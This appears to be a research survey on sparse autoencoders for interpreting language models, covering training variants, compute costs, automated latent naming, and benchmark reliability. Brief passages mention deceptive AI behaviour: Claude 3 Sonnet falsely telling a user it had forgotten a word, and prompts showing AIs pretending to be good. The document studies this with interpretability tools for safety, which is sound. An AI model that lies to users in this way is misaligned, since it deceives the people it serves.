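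Most of the analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed it at its highest value after the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the model switched to Arabic script. These results are fairly strong evidence that the model uses the latent's direction, because the SAE was trained only to reconstruct activations and had no information about their effect on the output.

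The Arabic latent was one of a few easy-to-test latents that the researchers picked. To judge more typical latents, one researcher rated a random sample of latents and neurons on a scale that went up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with the most similar latent from the second transformer, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

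An SAE can also pick up patterns that come from the text and have little to do with what the model has learned. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The trained model clearly contained more structure than the shuffled one.

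The 4,096 latents kept 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise caution about these figures, because rare features contribute little to them and some latents are hard to interpret.

### Removing the shrinkage

An L1 penalty limits the strength of active latents as well as their number, although only the number matters for sparsity. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two in the *Gated SAE*. One part of its encoder determines which latents are active, and another estimates their strengths. The penalty applies only to the first part. The two parts share most of their weights, so the encoder is barely larger, but each training step takes up to 50% more computation.

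Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for an equally good reconstruction at many of the sites tested, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Rescaling the latents of an ordinary SAE to undo the shrinkage gave only a small part of this improvement, so the L1 penalty must also have been distorting the directions. Human raters scored the Gated SAE latents 0.13 points higher for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

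Mostly the same team proposed a simpler solution, the *JumpReLU SAE*, in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). It gives each latent a threshold, sets readings below the threshold to zero and leaves readings above it unchanged. It replaces the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active latents. In the triangle example, an active latent now adds 0.2 to the loss whether its value is 1.9 or 2, so the best value is 2. Features weaker than about 0.45 are better left out, because including one adds more to the loss than it removes by reducing the error.

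The thresholds are hard to train. The training algorithm adjusts each weight according to how the loss responds to a tiny change in it, and a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the number of active latents. Over many tokens, though, a few readings will lie just above the threshold, and raising it slightly will switch off the latents for those readings. The average loss therefore changes smoothly, and the researchers estimate how fast from the readings that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, these SAEs rebuilt activations better than Gated SAEs with the same number of active latents.

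### Setting the number of latents directly

With any of these penalties, researchers have to find a suitable λ by trial and error. Gao and colleagues avoided this with the *TopK SAE*, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty that would shrink the latents, so its loss is just the squared error. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In Anthropic's tests, Gated and TopK SAEs performed about equally well, and both were clearly better than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

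A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every token, including tokens that carry very little information. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this constraint by applying the limit to a whole batch. With k = 32 and a batch of 4,096 activations, training keeps the 131,072 largest latent values, wherever they occur in the batch. In the paper's tests, some tokens used a single latent and others used more than 80. Many of the tokens that used very few were beginning-of-text markers, which have no earlier text to represent.

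After training, a fixed threshold replaces the limit so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. The finished SAE works like a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. On GPT-2, BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than JumpReLU at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstructions were also closer to the originals, but in most settings they harmed the model's predictions more than JumpReLU's did. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most practitioners use BatchTopK because it is much easier to train. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still used it.

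### General and specific latents in one dictionary

Making a dictionary larger can cause a general latent to split into narrow ones. Suppose a comma activates two features at right angles, "punctuation" and "comma", each with strength 1. Two latents, one for each feature, have a total value of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a value of only 1.41, so an L1 penalty favours the merged latent. A limit on the number of latents favours it too. If the same happens to full stops and question marks, the dictionary may have no latent for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that feature.

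*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes *Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, which counter this by changing the loss. The latents are ordered, and the SAE must rebuild each activation several times, first using only the earliest latents, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of the errors from all these attempts. A small group has too few latents to give every punctuation mark its own, so the early latents become general, and the later ones can add detail. In a made-up dataset whose true features were known, an ordinary SAE's general latents stopped activating whenever a more specific one was active, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed active.

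On Gemma-2-2B, this gave slightly worse reconstructions, but the latents were better for detecting and removing chosen concepts. That is probably a good trade-off for a developer who wants to edit a general feature. However, two training runs can still produce different latents (*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

### Beyond one token at one layer

An ordinary SAE describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. A *transcoder* has the same two-layer design, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its latents stand for steps in the layer's computation. A *crosscoder* learns one set of latents for several places, with a separate decoder for each. The places can be different layers of one model or matching layers of two models, such as a model before safety training and the same model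 after it.

Crosscoders are useful because the residual stream carries much of its content from layer to layer, so SAEs trained separately on each layer will find many of the same features. *ReSAE* (2026) addresses this repetition differently. It uses a linear formula to predict each chosen layer's activation from the previous chosen layer's, then trains an SAE only on the part of the activation that the formula doesn't predict.

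Long conversations create a similar problem, because an ordinary SAE produces a new list of active latents for every token, and many of these concern spelling or grammar. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, June 2026) instead averages the residual stream over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trains an SAE on the averages. Averaging mostly cancels out the details of particular words but keeps properties such as topic and tone. The SAE's design and loss stay the same. The researchers ran the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1.6 million turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Training the SAE on the averages took about an hour and a half on four H100 chips.

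In one example, the assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The right answer is 88. One of the turn-averaged SAE's most active latents was for incorrect answers to puzzles about digits. An ordinary SAE's top latents were about digits and arithmetic, and none indicated that the answer was wrong. Der and colleagues chose this example by hand, but they also ran a larger comparison judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that the judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The turn-averaged latents were worse for identifying the right turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary latents, which often match specific words.

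Averaging also discards where in the turn something happened, and a property that appears in only one sentence of a long answer may be too diluted to notice. Der and colleagues tried to get both kinds of latent from a single SAE by training half of its latents to rebuild the average and the full set to rebuild each token. Its normalised error on individual tokens was 0.167, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE, and its error on averages was 0.116, compared with 0.097 for the purely turn-averaged SAE.

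## Why does dictionary learning take so much compute, and what does it still miss?

Dictionary learning takes far more compute on a frontier model than on the small model that Der and colleagues used. Templeton and colleagues think finding every feature in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did, and they conclude that the field needs far more efficient algorithms. Rare features account for most of the compute, because finding them takes both a larger dictionary and more text.

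### The price of one dictionary

The encoder and the decoder each have one weight for every combination of a latent and a number in the activation. For each token, training takes about six operations per weight: two to run the SAE (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how the weight should change. With two matrices, this makes

operations ≈ 12 × width × latents × tokens,

where the width is how many numbers an activation has.

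Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, so any estimate of the compute is only illustrative. With a width of 8,192 and 16.8 million latents, the formula gives about 7 × 10²² operations, roughly a fifth of what it took to train GPT-3. Almost all latents are zero on any given token, so better software can reduce the compute by skipping the inactive ones. The encoder still has to compute every latent to find out which are active, so skipping saves at most five-sixths of the work.

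### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Because the compute needed depends on the number of latents times the number of training tokens, a fixed amount can train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations at small scale. The lowest loss they could reach fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute lowered it by about the same proportion. The best number of latents and the best number of training steps also followed power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. If the two grew equally fast, 100 times the compute would allow 10 times as many latents and 10 times as many training steps.

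They used these trends to plan the largest of three SAEs for the middle of the model:

| Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

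Dead latents account for a large part of the wasted compute. A latent that outputs zero on every token gets no correction from the training algorithm, so it tends to stay at zero, but the encoder still computes it for every token. When Templeton and colleagues trained 32 times as many latents, they got only about 11 times as many live ones. Their definition may exaggerate the problem slightly, because they counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would nearly always be counted as dead, even if it worked perfectly.

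Up to 90% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' dictionaries were dead before they made two changes. They initialized each latent's encoder row to equal its decoder column, and they added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones failed to. Only 7% of the latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead, so it had more live latents than Anthropic's largest dictionary, even though it had half as many latents in total.

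Fixing dead latents does not change how slowly the error falls. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula

normalised error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084),

where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own. Ten times as much compute removes only 18% of the second term, and halving that term takes nearly 4,000 times as much. The first term, 0.09, never goes away. Another of their fits puts this floor at about 17% for a dictionary with 256 active latents per token, so the exact figure is uncertain. They suggest that some of what remains could be noise, or structure of a kind that an SAE cannot describe. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

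### Concepts that are too rare

A dictionary with low error can still lack a particular feature. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in their largest dictionary.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested what determines whether a concept gets its own latent, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. For each concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a prompt that named it, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Sonnet write an explanation of each latent. A person then judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often its name appeared in the training text. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50%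 chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, about 60 times as many as OpenAI's SAE has. If learning a feature takes a fixed number of examples, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the training text also has to grow 60-fold, to about 2.4 trillion tokens. The compute in the illustrative estimate then rises about 3,600-fold, to roughly 2 × 10²⁶ operations for a single layer.

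Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes training after pretraining. A billion-latent dictionary for one layer could therefore take more compute to train than the model it describes.

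More optimistic assumptions lower the estimate considerably. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train an SAE grows only as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, training an SAE with a billion latents would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and skipping the inactive latents could reduce this to about 10²⁵. But Gao and colleagues say this trend can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would learn from less and less text. Even at 10²⁵ operations per layer, a model with 60 layers would require 6 × 10²⁶.

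Nobody knows how many features a complete dictionary would need. The number must be limited, because a model's weights have to specify how to compute every feature, but it could still be too large for a complete dictionary to be practical to train. The reconstruction may also capture a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. That may be enough for reconstruction, but a developer who wanted to switch off New York City would have no single latent to edit.

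Adding latents doesn't always add concepts. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones. The two larger dictionaries also have latents about earthquakes with no nearby match in the smallest, so some of the added latents do represent new concepts. Curved features can also use up latents. When researchers trained SAEs on points from a circle, extra latents slightly reduced the loss by dividing the circle into shorter arcs, even though the data contained no other features.

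### Every layer of a model

A dictionary describes only one place in a model, so following how the model reaches an answer takes many dictionaries. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in a few layers of the 27B version. They published more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the project took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, or about 15% as much as training Gemma 2 9B.

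Covering every layer was feasible because most of the dictionaries are small. Those that cover every layer have between 16,000 and 131,000 latents, and only a few layers have one with a million. If the rule from Sonnet also holds for Gemma, a dictionary with 131,000 latents will lack most concepts that appear much less often than once in 100,000 tokens. Training one that size on 8 billion tokens would take about a day on eight of Google's older chips, which could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds.

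With small dictionaries, running the language model takes more compute than training the SAE. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 18 billion for Gemma 2 9B. Training a 131,000-latent SAE on its residual stream takes about 6 billion per token. Lieberum and colleagues therefore ran the models once, saved the activations and reused them for several SAEs. Saving activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes of disk, and the whole project needed about 20 pebibytes. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days was still usually at least ten times cheaper than producing them again. Reading them back fast enough was also difficult, because a single SAE could use more than a gibibyte per second.

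SAE training may need far fewer stored activations. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov tested several types of SAE on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models and found that an SAE can train on the same stored activations repeatedly. Once the stored activations are varied enough, fresh ones do little to improve the reconstruction or the interpretability of the latents. Reusing activations probably helps less with rare features, since an SAE can't learn about a concept that never appears in the store.

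*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the suite to Google's newer Gemma 3 models, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The residual-stream dictionaries have up to a million latents, but only in four layers of each model.

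The suite also includes dictionaries that span several layers, which take especially large amounts of compute. If each latent can contribute to the reconstruction of its own layer and every later one, the compute a simple program needs grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive latents, so the compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead. They also built the multi-layer dictionaries from latents they had already trained on single layers, leaving out near-duplicates. Even so, they covered all the layers at once only for the two smallest models, and four layers at a time for the others.

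### What the reconstruction leaves out

Gao and colleagues measured how well GPT-4 predicts text when their SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. The reconstruction scores 98.2% on the usual scale, where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0% and keeping the real activation scores 100%. Yet with the reconstruction, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

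These two figures are compatible. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model's prediction loss is 2.00 with the real activation, 12.00 with zeros in its place and 2.18 with the reconstruction. Zeros add 10 to the loss and the reconstruction adds only 0.18, so it keeps 98.2% of the performance. But loss falls slowly as training compute increases. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.18, then using the reconstruction raises the loss as much as cutting training compute by 90%.

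The percentage looks high because setting the whole residual stream to zero practically destroys the model, so almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. The compute figure looks much worse because returns to compute diminish so steeply that even a small increase in loss corresponds to a huge reduction in compute. It doesn't mean that 90% of GPT-4's features are missing. Gao and colleagues consider the compute figure the more natural measure, and it is probably more useful for safety. The last tenfold increase in compute accounts for much of the difference between a frontier model and older ones, and some of the abilities that worry people may have come with it.

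We can't tell from either number what is missing. A model can lose much of what it knows and still predict most ordinary words correctly, so a missing feature that matters only in rare situations may barely change the average loss. McDougall and colleagues list two open problems: how to measure how much SAEs miss, and how much it matters in practice.

Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction harmed Gemma 2's predictions more than replacing attention or MLP outputs, although the SAEs reconstructed all three about equally well. They think this is because each attention or MLP layer adds only a small part of what the residual stream contains. Replacing activations in several layers at once could do more damage, which would be a problem for using dictionaries to trace a computation from layer to layer.

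Features missing from the dictionary account for only part of the error. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* divides the unexplained variance in Gemma 2 9B into missing features, error that a linear formula can predict, and error that it can't. A larger dictionary is an obvious remedy only for the missing features. Some of the remaining error arises because the encoder makes only one pass.

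Researchers can also reduce the damage without adding latents. McDougall and colleagues briefly trained some of their SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs (2025)* instead adjusts the language model to work better with the SAE's reconstructions. This can lower the loss, but researchers then study a slightly different model from the one people use.

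### Cheaper routes

Researchers can avoid training a dictionary by studying the model's own neurons, if they can make sense of them. If they do want a dictionary, they can save compute by sharing work between layers, as *Group-SAE (2024)* does by training SAEs for groups of layers. They can also adapt an existing dictionary. To get SAEs for the versions of Gemma 3 that Google had trained to follow instructions, McDougall and colleagues further trained the original models' SAEs on chat conversations. This was faster than training new SAEs from scratch, and it works because most latents carry over between versions.

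A developer who needs only the features for one subject can save even more compute by training a *domain-specific* dictionary. Cybersecurity or virology may make up a tiny part of ordinary web text, so a general dictionary needs a huge number of latents to cover them in detail. A domain-specific dictionary can need far fewer because nearly all of its training text is relevant.

Researchers compared three ways of making an SAE for a single subject in Gemma 2B, using between 1 and 10 million tokens of textbooks per subject. Training a general SAE further on the textbooks barely changed its latents, and their interpretations would have stayed the same. A small SAE trained from scratch restored the model's predictions about as well. A small SAE trained to reconstruct only what the general one had missed was slightly worse at restoring predictions, but its latents responded to rarer things. In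 a blind comparison, raters also found these latents more specific to the subject than those of the SAE trained from scratch.

That experiment used one small model and covered school and college subjects, for which text is plentiful. Finding millions of tokens about biological weapons or AI deception is harder, although a developer could have another model write some.

A domain-specific dictionary also loses part of the advantage that dictionary learning has over probes. A probe needs labelled examples for every property it is meant to detect, whereas a general dictionary needs a lot of compute to train, but only once, and then provides millions of latents, including ones nobody thought to look for. When Sonnet falsely told a user that it had forgotten a word, Templeton and colleagues noticed that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. They say they might not have predicted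 this, so they might not have included texts about inner conflict in the training data for a dictionary meant for studying deception.

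## How do researchers work out what a feature means?

The latents in a trained sparse autoencoder have numbers but no names. For example, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary is number 31,164,353. There are too many latents for people to read the texts that activate each one, so another language model usually names them.

### From a number to a name

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for working out what latents mean. They recorded where each latent was active in 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they marked the active tokens in 40 extracts of 32 tokens each and asked Llama 3.1 70B for a short description of the pattern. They tested the description on other extracts, half of which activated the latent. In *detection*, a scoring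 model uses the description to predict which extracts activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the tokens marked in an extract are the ones that activated the latent. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on either test.

A model's description of a latent depends on which extracts the model is given. One latent's strongest activations were all on the word "buffer", in contexts such as chemistry and computing. From these alone, the model described the latent as representing something that separates or protects, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When the extracts also included weaker activations, the new description added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The latent may therefore have more to do with a string of letters than with the idea of protection. But including weaker activations can also make a description worse.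 For a latent about food and leftovers, the description based on the strongest activations scored 0.89 on both tests, while the one based on the full range was a vague remark about prepositions and scored little better than guessing.

On average, the full range worked better. The median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and a quarter scored 0.63 or less on detection. Paulo and colleagues estimated that describing a million latents would cost $200 and scoring them by detection about $5,900. In an older test, which OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons, the scoring model predicts the activation strength at every token. That test costs at least five times as much.

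A description can do well on one test and badly on another. The pipeline described one latent as verbs that link a subject to additional information. This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scoring model could tell that a marked "is" fitted it. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in nearly every text. Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. One had no simple pattern in its activating texts, but turning it up made the model write words about reputation.

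Newer methods try to fix the weaknesses of relying on a single description. *SAGE* (2025) describes an AI agent that proposes several explanations for a latent, tests them on the autoencoder and revises them. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) leaves out the description, for instance by testing whether a judge can spot the one text in a group that doesn't activate the latent. This measures whether the latent has a recognizable pattern but doesn't produce a name for it.

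### Specificity and sensitivity

A name fits a latent well if the latent is both specific and sensitive to the named concept. A latent is *specific* if the concept is present whenever the latent is active, and *sensitive* if the latent is active whenever the concept is present. Statisticians call these measures precision and recall, respectively. Suppose a concept occurs at 1,000 tokens in a text, and a latent is active at 500 tokens, 450 of which involve the concept. The latent's specificity is 90% (450 of 500), but its sensitivity is 45% (450 of 1,000).

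Researchers can measure specificity by checking only the 500 active tokens. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, from 0 (the text is unrelated to the description) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the active text). Strong activations nearly always fitted the description, and weak ones fitted less well. For example, a latent for transport infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. The researchers had chosen these four latents because they were easy to interpret, but a random sample of latents also scored higher than neurons.

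Sensitivity is harder to measure because the 550 misses are scattered among 999,500 tokens where the latent is inactive. Someone reading those tokens at random would find about one miss in every 1,800. Researchers could instead collect texts about the concept, but they need a description to know what to collect. If the description is too broad, a latent that always activates for a narrower concept will look insensitive. Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity. As a basic check, they tested the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language.

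Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using descriptions of them. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 extracts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. In a dictionary with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most latents scored high on this test. But of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini probably don't explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

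Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is *absorption*. For example, a latent for words that start with S may be active on 95% of them but inactive on the rest because other latents already cover those words. Matryoshka SAEs reduce this problem. Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the largest dictionary's sample, so their averages may not apply to the latents that matter most for safety. A latent for harmful requests that misses an unknown share of them would be unreliable for detecting them, even if its name looks accurate.

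### Finding one latent among millions

A developer usually starts with a concept and needs to find its latent. The simplest way is to run the model on a prompt about the concept and list the most active latents. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents in Sonnet's largest dictionary were for:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
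3. phrases containing "Golden Gate"
4. "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
5. the names of famous landmarks

The top latents often concern only grammar or punctuation. Templeton and colleagues filtered these out with sets of contrasting prompts, keeping latents active on every prompt about the concept and on none of the others. Claude wrote some of the prompts, including examples of AIs pretending to be good. To find a latent for insecure code, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish secure programs from vulnerable ones using latent values, then looked at which latents it relied on.

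The developer can also start from a known latent and look at its nearest neighbours, the latents whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to its own. The neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Yosemite further away. This can turn up related latents that nobody would have thought to write a prompt for. All these searches depend on the automated descriptions, since the developer could learn nothing from a list of numbers.

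### Which latents affect the answer

The most active latents often aren't the ones that determine the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The right answer is Sacramento, because Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, and Sonnet's most likely alternative was Albany. To find the latents that contributed to the answer, they measured how each one affected the difference between the model's next-token scores for Sacramento and Albany.

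The direct way to measure this is ablation: set one latent to zero at one token, run the rest of the model and see how much the lead changes. With up to 300 active latents per token, even this short prompt takes thousands of runs. *Attribution* estimates all the effects at once. Running the model forwards and then backwards, as in training, gives a vector g, which describes how fast the lead changes as the residual stream moves in any direction. A latent's attribution is

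f × (g · d),

where f is the latent's value and d is its decoder direction. If f is 4 and g · d is 0.5, attribution predicts that removing the latent will reduce the lead by 2. The true reduction may be different, say 1.4, because attribution assumes that the later layers respond in a straight line, and they don't.

The five latents with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. Most of them would have been hard to find by activation alone. The Lakers latent, for example, was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, whereas eight of the ten with the highest attribution scores were. When the researchers instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team,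 the Bryant and Lakers latents still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents did not.

Templeton and colleagues describe the example as "somewhat cherry-picked". Comparing Sacramento with other words sometimes turned up latents for trivia questions in general, and for some prompts the method found no intermediate steps. They suspect that in those cases most of the computation happens before or after the middle layer, where they trained their dictionaries.

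Even a latent that reliably accompanies a behaviour may have little influence on it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues tested this in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026), using latents that predict wrong answers. They gave two small Gemma 3 models questions from eight multiple-choice datasets, varying the wording and answer order. Given one wrong and one right answer, a classifier that used latent values would pick out the wrong one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

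Many of the predictive latents tracked something superficial, such as the answer's letter, the prompt's format or the topic. The researchers filtered these out, then kept only latents whose directions affected the scores of the right answer or the strongest wrong one, which left 55 candidates. They edited one latent at a time, setting it to zero or to its average, or turning it up by one of three amounts.

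Of 41,280 edits at the question or the answer options, 35 changed a wrong answer to the right one and 36 did the reverse. Editing the chosen latents corrected 0.19% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random active latents. The chosen latents therefore had some influence, but far too little to be useful for fixing errors. Larger models might behave differently, and editing many latents together might have a larger effect. Still, switching off a latent that is active whenever a model deceives people may not stop the deception.

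### Grading whole dictionaries

Researchers who design a new type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) need to know whether its latents are better overall. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) brings together eight tests and applies them to more than 200 SAEs of seven types.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How well the model predicts text with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation |
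| Automated interpretation | How well a language model can predict activations from its own description of a latent |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents can detect a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment |
| Absorption | How often a general latent is silent because other latents have taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
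| Unlearning | Whether editing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing gender latents stops a biased probe from using gender to guess a person's job |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one job harms only the probe for that job |

Different dictionaries did best on different tests. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight, though not on reconstruction. Larger dictionaries generally had better reconstructions and descriptions, but most types got worse at keeping concepts separate as they grew. Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the results into one score, because any weighting of the tests would be arbitrary.

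In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, checked whether five of its eight tests can be trusted. Chanin also checked a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

Chanin ran each test five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. Most scores barely changed, but the TPP score varied by 39% of its average when the test removed ten latents. When it removed 50, the average score was 0.094, and two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart.

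Chanin next checked whether scores improve as an SAE trains. When the tests removed 500 latents, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different design scored best for each random start.

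Finally, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, a set of artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so that each dictionary's true quality could be measured. Sparse probing scores mostly rose with true quality. When the TPP test removed ten latents, its scores were almost unrelated to how closely a dictionary matched the true directions. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR, and considers the 113-dataset version of sparse probing the most reliable test. The artificial features are all single directions, so this check can't show how well the tests work on curved features. It also couldn't include automated interpretation or RAVEL, because they need real language.

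In another experiment, Chanin shuffled a dictionary's decoder, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. The automated interpretation score stayed at 0.79, because that test depends only on when latents are active. The RAVEL score, which depends on the effects of edits, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Editing a latent moves the model's activation along the latent's decoder direction, so even an excellent score for the latent's name doesn't show that the edit will affect the concept it names.

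## Do the features belong to the model or to the method?

A latent can have an accurate name and still reflect the training method more than the model. If dictionary learning finds the model's own units, larger dictionaries should keep the latents of smaller ones, separate training runs should return the same latents, and each latent should be active whenever its feature is present. Experiments partly contradict all three expectations. Latents for common features tend to reappear across dictionaries, while those for rarer features depend much more on the dictionary's size and random starting weights.

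### One latent becomes eleven

Claude 3 Sonnet's single San Francisco latent became two and then eleven, which is an example of *feature splitting*. Templeton and colleagues found that the new latents point in similar directions to the old one.

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. Anyone who wants to edit the "starts with L" feature can easily find both.

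Specific latents often replace the general one, even though the model may well represent both. The sparsity penalty encourages this, as it did with commas and punctuation. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that if the number of latents is unlimited, the best dictionary has one latent for every direction in which an activation lies, measured from the constant offset. This is because whenever two latents are active together, a new latent that points straight at that activation can rebuild it equally well with a smaller L1 penalty. On made-up data in the shape of a cross, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

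A language model's activations lie in far more than four directions, so splitting could continue almost indefinitely. Finding eleven San Francisco latents therefore doesn't show that Sonnet has eleven San Francisco features.

### Why "short" doesn't activate "starts with S"

In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some examples. This is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent stays in the dictionary and looks accurate.

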